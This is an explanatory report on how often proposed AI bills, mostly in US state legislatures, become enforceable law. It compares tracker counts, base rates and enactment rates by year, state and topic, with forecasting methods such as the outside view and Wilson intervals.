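# How often proposed AI legislation becomes enforceable law

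## How a bill becomes enforceable law, and what a base rate is

A bill is a draft law put before a legislature. Most bills, including those on artificial intelligence, never become law. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker maintained by the government relations firm MultiState, puts the broad count of AI bills introduced in the 50 US states in 2025 at 1,208. The great majority of them did not become law that year. To judge how likely binding AI safety rules are, and by when, a reader has to decide what counts as a binding rule and then find out how often similar bills have become binding. The base rate of an outcome is the share of comparable past cases in which it occurred.

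An imaginary US state bill can illustrate the path to enforceable law. It would require developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, to publish a plan for handling severe risks and to report serious incidents, with fines for those who do neither. California, New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

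### From filing to signature

A legislator introduces the bill, and the presiding officer or clerk sends it to a committee. Many bills get no further. In the US Congress, whose procedure the states broadly share, committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair picks the few that get attention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*. Those bills get a hearing, where witnesses comment on the proposal, or a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A chair who dislikes a bill can block it by taking no action. A few legislatures limit this power. In South Dakota, one-third of a chamber's members can "smoke out" a stalled bill and force it to the floor, as CSG Midwest's *Do any Midwestern states require that all bills receive a legislative hearing* (2023) explains.

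After a committee approves a bill, it goes on a calendar, a list of bills the chamber may take up. In the US House, majority leaders decide which of those bills the chamber takes up. In the US Senate, three-fifths of the members must often vote to end debate before a simple majority can pass a bill. Many states also set a crossover deadline, the date by which a bill must leave its first chamber.

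The second chamber then takes the bill through its own committees, calendar and vote, and both chambers must pass identical text. In Congress, the second chamber usually accepts the first chamber's text unchanged. Otherwise, the two chambers exchange amendments or appoint a conference committee to negotiate a compromise, and the final text may impose narrower duties than the original bill.

The executive acts last. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and rarely does. State rules vary. In most states, a bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it, but eleven states allow a "pocket veto", in which a bill dies if the governor doesn't act on it after the session ends, according to MultiState's guide to session dates. Idaho's legislature cannot override a veto issued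 after it adjourns.

According to the same guide, most state bills stall without being enacted or voted down. The fact that a bill has not been voted down is therefore poor evidence that it is likely to pass.

### From signature to enforceable law

If the governor signs the imaginary bill, it is enacted but may not bind anyone yet. State laws typically take effect 60 or 90 days after enactment or after the legislature adjourns, according to the law firm Steptoe, but a bill can set its own date, and legislators can postpone it. The statute may also let officials decide details, such as what an incident report must contain. California still faced such choices a year after it passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, and Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that those choices will affect AI governance well outside the state.

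Courts can also delay enforcement. Colorado enacted a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. Legislators could not agree on amendments but postponed the effective date to June 30, 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, alleging that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's attorney general then joined them in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case, since the legislature might replace the law. A magistrate judge ruled that the state could not investigate or penalise any violation occurring up to 14 days after the court's decision on an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

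So a bill can pass, and even be signed, without being enforceable. From here on, "enforceable law" means an enacted law whose duties are in force, that no court or higher law blocks, and under which someone can seek a penalty or remedy. California's SB 1047, an earlier and broader frontier bill, passed both chambers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so a forecaster who treated passage as success would have counted a bill that never became law. Almost two years after Colorado's governor signed the state's law, no company yet had to comply with it.

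The definition requires an enforcer who could act, even if none has yet. A first case is stronger evidence that a law is enforceable, provided the case rests on that law. In August 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. His office announced a subpoena in September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November Bonta sued, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit may not count as the first enforcement of SB 53, because Pho had reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that the law did not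 cover the OpenAI hack. State attorneys general often police AI under older consumer protection, privacy and licensing statutes instead (PYMNTS, *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice*, 2026).

### Who may propose a law

A proposal's odds of becoming law depend heavily on how hard it was to make. Filing a bill in a US legislature is so easy that it is weak evidence of support for the bill. Any member can file bills, often many, and members frequently file matching versions in both chambers. Presidents can suggest a bill to Congress, but only a member can introduce it. MultiState (2024) counted 246,405 bills across the states in the 2023–24 sessions, including 24,284 in New York. California's legislature had 5,564 and has since capped each member at 35 per two-year session, which still allows about 4,200.

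Parliamentary systems distinguish bills by who introduces them. In the United Kingdom, ministers introduce government bills, and the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its time. Every other MP or peer can introduce only a private member's bill. The UK Parliament's standing orders give these bills precedence over government business on thirteen Fridays a session. The Hansard Society (2024), a research group on Parliament, estimates that this provides about 65 hours. Bills chosen in a members' ballot have priority on the first seven of those Fridays. If a backbench MP introduced the imaginary safety bill, it would compete with every other private member's bill for those hours, but if a minister introduced the same text, the government could schedule it in its own time.

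The European Commission, the European Union's executive, introduces EU legislation, which members of the Parliament normally cannot do. The Commission's *Law-making process* calls this power the right of initiative. The Commission consults the public, assesses the likely effects and then publishes a proposal. The Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, can amend it over as many as two readings and a final conciliation. If the Commission rejects an amendment, the Council can overrule it only unanimously. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal that it thinks the amendments have changed too much.

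Raw success rates are hard to compare across systems because the European Commission discards weak ideas before they become proposals, while US committees discard them after trackers have already counted them as bills. This difference in timing could entirely explain a higher EU rate.

### Session end, carry-over and dissolution

Every bill also has a deadline. A bill in Congress expires if it does not become law before the current two-year Congress ends, and a member must then introduce a new one to try again. Most states also work in two-year terms, but they differ on whether unfinished bills carry over from the first year to the second. Of the 44 states that entered the second year of a term in 2026, 23 allowed carry-over and 21 did not, according to MultiState's AI tracker. Carry-over can have conditions. In California, a first-year bill must pass its first chamber by January 31 of the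 second year (Micheli, 2022, *The Return of Carryover Bills*).

A forecaster who marks a bill as dead at its first missed deadline will sometimes be wrong, because the bill can still pass. Iowa legislators send bills that have missed a cutoff to tax and spending committees, which are exempt from it, and Washington's legislature waives its cutoffs for bills it certifies as necessary for the budget. Governors or legislatures can also revive a bill by calling a special session on its subject.

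In Britain, whether an unfinished bill can survive depends on whether a session or a whole parliament is ending. Prorogation ends a session. The government may then carry a bill over into the next one, but only a minister can propose this, only for a minister's bill, and only once, according to *Carrying Over Bills* (2024), the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's guide for government drafters. The Commons must normally finish the bill within twelve months of its first reading. Dissolution ends the whole parliament before a general election, and ordinary public bills do not survive it. Peers carried over the Birmingham Commonwealth Games Bill in 2019 and gave it a third reading, but it was lost weeks later when Parliament dissolved. Governments usually rush some bills through in the last days before a dissolution, a period that the Institute for Government calls the "wash-up", but they need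 the opposition's cooperation.

An election is less likely to end an EU proposal than a British bill, which falls if it has not passed by then. Under Rule 250 of the European Parliament's procedure, unfinished business lapses at the end of a term unless the new Parliament's leaders decide to resume it, and in practice they resume most of it. Grošek (2024) reports in *Unfinished business from the ninth term* that about 174 files under the ordinary procedure were open in July 2024. After the 2019 election, the leaders resumed 37 files that had not yet had a first-reading vote, along with many more that had, and asked the Commission to withdraw 12 proposals. Eunews reported that a directive on civil liability for AI was among the files left open in 2024. For a file like that, the election meant a delay and a new political decision.

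### Base rates and the outside view

Two kinds of evidence can help predict whether a bill will become law. The first is information about the bill itself, such as who sponsors it, who opposes it and what the governor has hinted. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this singular information in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. The second is knowledge of how similar cases turned out, which they called distributional information, or base-rate data. They argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. In their earlier experiments, reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4*, subjects judged outcomes by how well they fitted an impression, with little regard for how common the outcomes were.

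The 1977 report calls reasoning from the details of a case the "internal approach" and reasoning from the record of similar cases the "external approach". These are now called the inside view and the outside view, and *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) already uses the first term. One reason to take the outside view is that people are bad at judging intuitively how likely it is that at least one of many possible problems will occur. A building opens on time only if there is no strike, late delivery or freak weather, and although each is unlikely, the chance of at least one may be large. The same is true of a bill, which any one of several problems can stop.

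In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes the experience that gave him the idea. He was leading a team in Israel writing a school textbook on decision making, and its members guessed they would finish in about two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had done. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox already knew this when he made his own guess of about two years. The book took eight more years. Kahneman concedes that such a close match was a fluke and proves nothing. He claims only that a well-chosen set of past cases shows roughly what range to expect.

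Choosing the set, called the reference class, is the hard part. Kahneman and Tversky described the trade-off between the size of a class and its similarity to the case at hand, using the example of a publisher forecasting a book's sales. All hardcover novels are a large but very mixed class, while the author's previous books are close matches but may be too few. For the imaginary safety bill, the class of all bills in the state includes thousands of cases, most of which have nothing in common with it. The class of all AI bills is closer, but it mixes bills that create study commissions with bills that impose duties on companies. Frontier safety bills are the closest match, but there are so few that a single veto noticeably changes the rate. No rule settles the choice, so computing rates for more than one class is useful to see how much they differ.

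A forecast starts from the base rate, and the details of the case can then move it. Kahneman and Tversky proposed moving it only as far as details of that kind have proved predictive. In their example, books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, and an editor guesses that a new one will sell 12,000. If the editor can pick the better seller from a pair 80 percent of the time, the guess gets a weight of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1), and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. They offered the procedure as a suggestion that nobody had yet tested systematically.

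### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can also build the estimate up from the steps. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a bill becomes enforceable law is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(enforceable) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × …

Each A is a step, and the vertical bar means "given". The table applies this to the imaginary bill, with invented numbers.

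| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves its first committee | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both chambers pass one text | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Governor signs | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Duties take effect by the forecast date | 0.80 | 0.096 |
| Nothing blocks them and an enforcer is able to act | 0.75 | 0.072 |

The same bill has a 15 percent chance of passing, a 12 percent chance of enactment and about a 7 percent chance of becoming enforceable law.

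The word "given" matters because legislators have often amended a bill to avoid a veto by the time it reaches the governor's desk. Suppose the governor would sign the bill as filed with a probability of only 0.4. The table should use the higher probability that the governor signs the bill given that it has reached the desk. Using 0.4 would wrongly halve the final answer.

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver had given Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and assigning 50 percent to each. Once Trump had passed four stages, this method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while his chance on prediction markets was 74 percent. Yudkowsky argued that people fail to update enough on the success of earlier stages, give middling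 probabilities to steps that are nearly certain, and forget that an outcome can come about in more than one way. Some readers objected that he was condemning a sound method for its misuse, and one recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used such breakdowns all the time.

For legislation, the objectors have the stronger argument, at least where records exist, because counting how many of the bills that left committee went on to pass lets someone measure a conditional probability rather than imagine it. Multiple routes are still a difficulty, since legislators can fold a failed bill's text into another bill, attach it to one that is sure to pass, or file it again next session. The product in the table is the chance for one bill, so it understates the chance that the bill's duties become law by some route.

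## Deciding what to count: AI bills, AI laws and the trackers that list them

Trackers of AI legislation differ on what counts as an AI bill and what counts as an AI law, so they report different rates of enactment. In the 2025 US state sessions, about 12 percent of AI bills became law by one count and about 9 percent by another. Only about 2 percent of all AI bills became laws that put specific duties on companies building or using AI. These figures measure different things, and none is simply wrong.

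### What each tracker includes

Nobody keeps an official list of AI bills, so counts come from consultants, universities, industry bodies and advocacy groups, each with its own rule for what to include. One of the broadest, MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, lists 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025, up from 634 and 99 in 2024. MultiState tracks bills for hundreds of clients with different interests, so its total includes budget items, study committees, and measures on self-driving cars and facial recognition, as MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains.

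Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) used a much narrower rule in *The State of State AI*. They work for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit that studies data policy, and wanted to count the bills most likely to matter to companies. They left out criminal statutes, bills that mention AI in passing, and whole fields such as elections, housing and public education, but kept bills on government use of AI that would probably impose requirements on vendors. This left 210 bills.

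Two university teams count AI laws but not the state bills that failed, so their figures can't be used to calculate how often bills become law. *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, from New York University's Center on Technology Policy (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025), counts 159 AI laws. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 150, including only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence".

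The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) keeps a database sorted by topic, which held 1,033 AI bills for 2025 when FPF's team used it. PYMNTS (2025) reported an NCSL analyst's figures of roughly 1,000 bills and about 100 laws. Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, tracked nearly 600 bills, and Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025) tracked 260. CAID's *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States*, from a University of Denver centre, separates "core" bills, whose main subject is AI, from bills in which AI is a tool within some other policy.

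| Year and tracker | What it includes | Bills | Laws | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, MultiState | Anything related to AI, broadly defined | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| 2025, Gluck and colleagues | Bills that could affect private companies' AI | 210 | 20, of which 9 unsigned | 9.5% |
| 2025, NCSL | AI bills in 18 topics | about 1,000 | about 100 | about 10% |
| 2025, Transparency Coalition | AI-related bills, to late October | nearly 600 | 73 | about 12% |
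| 2025, Brookings | AI-related measures, to 27 June | 260 | 22 | 8.5% |
| 2025, CAID | Bills mainly about AI | 657 | not given | none |
| 2025, Brennen and colleagues | AI laws, within a wider count of technology laws | not given | 159 | none |
| 2025, Stanford HAI | Laws containing "artificial intelligence" | not given | 150 | none |
| 2024, MultiState | As for 2025 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% |
| 2024, Stanford's AI Index | AI-related laws | 629, from a secondary summary | 131 | 20.8% |

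The two rates for 2024 are based on almost the same number of bills, so they differ because the sources count different numbers of laws. The count of 131 in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) is broad. It includes a Massachusetts act that allocates $1.26 billion to information technology, $25 million of it for AI, and a New York act that requires social media companies to disclose their terms of service. Searching for a phrase can also miss laws that regulate AI under another name, and Stanford HAI acknowledges that its filter probably captures only some of the relevant laws.

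The 629 figure deserves more suspicion because it comes from *Five AI policy takeaways from the new Stanford HAI Index Report* (2025), a summary that credits the Index, but the Index's own state figures cover only enacted laws. The summary also gives 211 as the number of AI bills in Congress, while the Index gives 221. The 21 percent rate may therefore come from dividing laws chosen under one rule by bills chosen under another.

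Mixing trackers can also create a false trend. Combining the AI Index's figure for 2024 with MultiState's for 2025 would suggest that the success rate nearly halved, from 21 to 12 percent, but MultiState's figures alone show a drop from 16 to 12 percent. The number of AI laws also grew at different rates between the two years, by 45 percent in MultiState's count and 15 percent in the AI Index's.

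### What moves the figure

The count depends most on how broadly the topic is defined. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) gathered 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 that touch on AI, excluding those on self-driving cars, and judged that 33 of them regulate AI developers or deployers (businesses that use an AI system, which someone else may have built). For the same three years, Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 state laws with direct or indirect implications for such companies. So the number of state AI laws passed in those years is 276 or 27, depending on what the person asking cares about.

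Companion bills, near-identical texts filed in both chambers, lower the enactment rate. MultiState merges New York's companions when it counts laws but not when it counts bills. A New York proposal filed in both houses and signed into law therefore counts as two bills and one law, a success rate of 50 percent instead of 100. Nobody has published the number of companion pairs among the 1,208 bills. If there were 200, counting each pair once would reduce the total to 1,008 proposals and raise the rate from 11.9 to 14.3 percent.

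Legislators also fold several bills into one law, with the same effect. New York's 2025 budget act contains both a rule on AI companions (chatbots that simulate a personal relationship) and a requirement that sellers disclose when an algorithm has set a personalised price. A tracker records the act as one law and would count any separate bills that had proposed these rules as failures, although their substance passed. Stanford HAI warns of the same problem with the annual US defense authorization, which absorbs many smaller bills.

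Some bills carry over from one year to the next, which makes annual counts less exact. Virginia's legislative term ran from 2024 to 2025, and MultiState's 2025 list includes two laws its governor signed in 2024. A bigger problem is that many of the 1,208 bills were still pending when 2025 ended. The 12 percent is the share of the 1,208 that had passed by then, so the eventual rate can only be the same or higher.

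Counting resolutions can inflate the enactment rate, because a single chamber can adopt a simple resolution without the governor, and it usually binds nobody. A tracker that counts "measures" may include them. But the label alone isn't a safe reason to exclude a measure. Delaware used a joint resolution to create a programme for testing AI agents under supervision, and Gluck and colleagues describe it as enacted.

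The number of laws also depends on the date of the count. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that the New York University team had found 121 AI laws by 1 July 2025, so a count that stopped there would have missed 38 of the year's 159. The figure for the same date in 2026 was 109. The Brookings rate has the same problem because many of its 260 measures were still pending in late June. A few weeks matter less late in the year. In November, MultiState had counted 136 laws from 1,136 bills. Hayden correctly gives this rate as 12 percent, although the figure on MultiState's own page was 10 percent.

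FPF's count errs in the opposite direction. Gluck and colleagues use "enacted" for any bill that both chambers have passed and enrolled, meaning that the final text is ready for the governor. Nine of their 20 enacted bills, eight in California and one in New York, were still waiting for a signature. Counting only signed bills gives 11 of 210, or 5.2 percent. Six of the nine later became law, including the two frontier safety bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. MultiState's list of new laws does not include the other three, all from California. Without those three, the total is 17 of 210, or 8.1 percent.

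### From 144 laws to 28

MultiState sorted the 144 laws it counted for 2025 by what they require and who must comply, so a forecaster can exclude those that don't bind AI companies.

| Laws still counted | Number | Share of 1,208 bills |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-related laws | 144 | 11.9% |
| Without the 27 that contain no mandate | 117 | 9.7% |
| Without the 22 that bind only public bodies | 95 | 7.9% |
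| Without the 67 on deepfakes | 28 | 2.3% |

The 27 laws without a mandate do things like set up a task force or allow autonomous vehicle testing. Most of the deepfake laws punish the person who makes or spreads a realistic fake image, audio recording or video. The remaining 28 laws put specific mandates on private developers or deployers.

The four groups add up to 144, and those in the November version (26, 19, 65 and 26) add up to 136, so MultiState seems to have put each law in only one group, even though the subjects overlap. For example, a Texas law, SB 441, requires apps and websites that host deepfakes to remove sexual ones within 72 hours of a reasonable request. MultiState left it out of the mandate group even though it imposes a duty on companies. The group does include two other laws on sexual deepfakes, one from California and one from Texas.

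FPF's list, by Gluck and colleagues, is a second check on who counts as bound. It has 20 enacted bills with direct implications for industry, while MultiState's November list has 26 mandate laws, and only 12 appear on both. Some of the mismatch comes from FPF's exclusions, such as housing, but some looks more like a difference of judgement. For example, FPF includes three laws that MultiState doesn't, which are Connecticut's SB 1295, which makes companies assess the impact of certain automated decisions, Montana's SB 212, with its risk policy for AI in critical infrastructure, and Utah's SB 226, on telling consumers that they are dealing with AI. Adding these three and the Texas deepfake law to the 28 would raise the rate only to 2.6 percent.

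Most of the 28 have little to do with AI safety in the sense of severe risks. Oregon's HB 2748 stops anything that isn't human from using certain nursing titles, and California's AB 578 requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a person. MultiState calls only two of the year's laws AI safety laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which is 0.17 percent of the 1,208 bills.

A fair base rate for a bill that contains a private-sector mandate would count only bills that proposed one, but MultiState's published totals don't separate them. Most of the 1,208 bills proposed no such mandate and could not have created one even if they passed, so neither 2.3 nor 0.17 percent is the right starting point.

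NCSL's database gives a rough count of bills with private-sector mandates. Gluck and colleagues sorted most of its bills into 295 that impose obligations on industry and 685 that don't. The NCSL analyst counted more bills aimed at the private sector, about 450. With 28 mandate laws, the success rate would be between 6 and 10 percent. This is only a rough estimate, because the counts of laws and bills come from different trackers. Even so, the chance that a bill with a private-sector mandate becomes law is probably several times 2.3 percent. But a bill can lose much of its mandate before it passes. Legislators removed many of the private-sector duties from Texas's TRAIGA (HB 149), which still counts as a mandate law.

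### FPF's rates by category

Gluck and colleagues also publish enactment rates by theme: 15 percent for bills on particular uses of AI, 24 percent for bills on particular technologies, and 26 percent for bills on liability and accountability. All three are well above the overall rate of 9 percent, which is impossible if the themes divide up the bills and laws behind that overall rate.

Part of the explanation is that the 210 bills used to calculate the 9 percent include those on government use and strategy, while the 20 enacted bills do not. Future of Privacy Forum's *2025 Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* (2025), a preview of the same report, listed 16 enacted laws from the same 210 bills, including six about government use, although its heading gave the total as 22. The final report dropped those six laws from the enacted count but kept the government bills in the denominator. According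 to its supplement, 76.2 percent of the 210 bills, or 160, put obligations on industry. Dividing the 20 enacted bills by those 160 gives 12.5 percent.

The rest of the explanation is double counting. The report names the enacted bills under each theme, so a reader can recompute the rates.

| Theme | Bills | Enacted bills named | Recomputed rate | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular uses | 67 | 9 | 13% | 15% |
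| Particular technologies | 47 | 10 | 21% | 24% |
| Liability and accountability | 38 | 8 | 21% | 26% |

The three themes list 27 named bills, but only 20 different ones, because six appear under more than one theme, including Utah's law on mental health chatbots, which appears under all three. This overlap accounts for most of the discrepancy, but a gap of two to five percentage points remains in every row, and neither the report nor its supplement explains it. The published rates would require about 10, 11 and 10 enacted bills. For forecasting, the 12.5 percent rate is a better choice than the theme rates, as is 10.6 percent (17 of 160) if the three Californian bills missing from MultiState's list are excluded.

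### Choosing a numerator and a denominator

The imaginary frontier safety bill can serve as the test case for a procedure.

1. Write down the outcome and the date before opening any tracker. For this bill it might be "the governor signs a law that puts duties on AI developers before the legislative term ends".
2. Put in the denominator only bills that would have produced that outcome had they passed as filed. Study commissions and rules for state agencies come out, and so do laws against individuals who make deepfakes.
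3. Apply the same rule to the laws, and read them. One person can read 28 statutes in a few days. Nobody will read 1,208 bills, but a random sample of 100 shows roughly what share belongs in the denominator.
4. Count proposals, not filings. Merge companion bills, and if a bill's text passed inside another law, record a success.
5. Follow each bill until the term ends and the governor has acted.
6. Repeat the count with a second tracker. If the two rates are far apart, carry both into the forecast.

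Chance has more influence on the rate when the class is small, and a confidence interval shows how much. If x of n bills became law, the observed rate is p = x/n, and the usual textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). That formula works badly when successes are few. The Wilson score interval is safer:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 28 laws from 1,208 bills, the interval runs from 1.6 to 3.3 percent. That is narrow, but it accounts only for chance. Changing the denominator to bills that would bind companies moves the estimate far outside the interval.

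There are too few frontier bills to estimate their enactment rate precisely. In FPF's chart, 2.9 percent of the bills, or six or seven, are in the category of frontier and foundation models, and two of them became law. If there were seven, the observed rate is 29 percent. The textbook formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of −5 to 62 percent, although a rate can't be negative. Wilson's formula gives 8 to 64 percent. If New York's governor had vetoed the RAISE Act, the observed rate would have been 14 percent.

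Both formulas also assume that bills succeed or fail independently. But legislators copy one another's texts and react to the same lobbying, so seven bills provide less information than seven independent trials would, and the range should be even wider.

When none of the n bills in a class has passed, the next one may still pass, and the upper limit on its chance is approximately 3/n at 95 percent confidence. MultiState counted about a dozen bills in 2025 that would have put broad mandates on deployers, and none of those on algorithmic discrimination became law. With 12 failures, the upper limit is 25 percent. Brennen and colleagues describe the same failed discrimination bills as "dozens", and 36 failures would lower the limit to about 8 percent.

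## How often AI bills pass in US states, and how the rest die

State legislatures passed about 16 percent of the AI bills filed between 2019 and 2024. The rate was about 12 percent in 2025 and will probably be 8 or 9 percent for 2026. It has fallen because legislators file many more bills than they used to, while the number of laws has grown slowly or not at all. Most failed bills never get a vote in a full chamber. Governors veto only a few bills, but some of those would have put heavy duties on companies.

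### The rate from 2019 to 2026

*Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, by Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn of Virginia Commonwealth University, covers the most years of any count. It combines NCSL's annual lists and counts 888 AI bills in the 50 states and Washington, DC, of which legislators approved 142, or 16.0 percent. Fifteen of the 142 were "adopted" rather than enacted, including resolutions such as Hawaii's SR 123, which endorses principles for AI but is not binding. Without those 15, the rate is 14.3 percent. Two-thirds of the bills date from 2023 and 2024, so the six-year average mostly describes those two years.

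The table's totals for 2024 and 2025 come from MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, which uses a broader definition of an AI bill.

| Year | Bills | Laws | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | 888 | 142 | 16.0% |
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| 2026 (estimate) | at least 1,561 | 125 to 147 | 8 to 9% |

The last row is an estimate because no full-year total for 2026 seems to have appeared by early December. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. Longterm Wiki, summarising MultiState's tracker, gives 1,561 bills by March, so the final total is likely to be higher and the rate lower.

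The number of laws is harder to estimate. Brennen had counted 109 by 1 July 2026, 12 fewer than a year earlier. Adding another 38 in the second half of the year, as in 2025, would bring the total to 147, while the same proportional increase would bring it to 143. The low estimate of 125 adds only the laws already known, about 15 from California and the Illinois frontier law. These pass rates divide one tracker's count of laws by another's count of bills. The same method gives a 2025 pass rate of 13 percent instead of 12, so the mismatch is too small to explain the fall in the rate.

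Fewer states are passing AI laws, too. Brennen found that 29 had done so by 1 July 2026, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. He suggests that federal pressure may have discouraged some legislatures, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money. But he found no simple pattern by party or by the amount of money at stake. Legislative calendars could account for up to four states in the drop of ten. MultiState points out that Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

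California was not among the 29, because its governor makes most of his decisions in September. On 31 August 2026, the last day of the session, legislators passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto them. He had 1,160 bills of all kinds to decide, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto?* (2026).

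The final day's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), describes 11 AI measures, including limits on dismissing workers by algorithm and a ban on deleting the digital watermarks that identify AI-generated material. Newsom had already signed two bills on chatbots and two that set up independent audits of AI systems, for a total of about 15. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions had asked him to sign nine AI bills, and that he signed seven and vetoed the two meant to protect health care workers.

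### Whether AI bills do worse than other bills

MultiState says that less than 15 percent of all state bills become law on average. AI bills did slightly better than that in 2024 and may have done slightly worse in 2025. Because "less than 15 percent" is an upper limit, not a measured rate, the comparison can't show small differences, but it does show that AI bills aren't much less likely to pass than state bills in general.

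It would be more useful to compare bills that regulate AI companies with bills that regulate other businesses, such as insurers or chemical makers, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The average pass rate for all state bills includes many that no organised group opposes, so bills that impose duties on an industry are likely to pass less often than average, whether or not they concern AI.

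Whether an AI bill passes depends more on the state than on the bill's subject. New York's legislators filed 128 of the 888 bills in the Virginia Commonwealth count and passed three. Maryland's passed 14 of 46, and Utah's passed eight of nine. Leaving out New York raises the national passage rate from 16 to 18 percent. New York's legislators file far more bills on every subject than legislators elsewhere, so its low passage rate probably has little to do with AI.

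Colorado's pass rate is near the top of the range. CAID (2026), the University of Denver centre, lists 38 Colorado bills up to early 2026 whose main subject was AI, and 13 of them (34 percent) became law. Nine of the 38 were new bills from the 2026 session, and if none of those had yet passed, the rate for the older ones was 45 percent. The national rate of 12 percent is therefore much too low a starting estimate for a Colorado bill and too high for a New York bill.

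Based on Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's percentages, Republican-controlled legislatures approved about 25 percent of their AI bills, and Democratic-controlled ones about 13 percent. New York accounts for some of the gap, since the Democratic rate is 16 percent without it. The content of the bills explains some of the rest. Democratic-controlled legislatures saw more proposals to regulate private companies, while Republican-controlled ones put more emphasis on regulating the government's own use of AI.

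### Rates by topic

Bills that would bind companies pass about half as often as bills about the government's own AI. The table's rates for 2019–2024 come from Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's topic counts, and those for 2025 come from Gluck and colleagues. The 2026 row combines Brennen's count of chatbot laws with the number of bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

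| Topic | Period | Bills | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies and task forces | 2019–2024 | 169 | 36 | 21% |
| Government use | 2019–2024 | 296 | 52 | 18% |
| Responsible use, mainly rules against discrimination | 2019–2024 | 138 | 16 | 12% |
| Private-sector use | 2019–2024 | 264 | 23 | 9% |
| Health care | 2025 | about 18 | 4 | about 22% |
| Chatbots | 2025 | 8 or 9 | 4 | about 50% |
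| Chatbots | 2026 | about 126 | at least 16 | 13% |
| High-risk automated decisions | 2025 | 24 | 0 | 0% |

About half the bills from 2019–2024 fall under more than one topic. Even so, the gap between the passage rates for government use and private-sector use is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 9 percent rate for private-sector use slightly overstates how often binding rules pass, because some of the approved measures in that category, such as Maryland's HB 582, offer companies money.

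IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) that NCSL tracked 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025, up from 86 in 2023. Other counts from the same database are lower. Dividing MultiState's 28 mandate laws by 589 gives a rate of 5 percent, compared with 6 to 10 percent using the lower counts.

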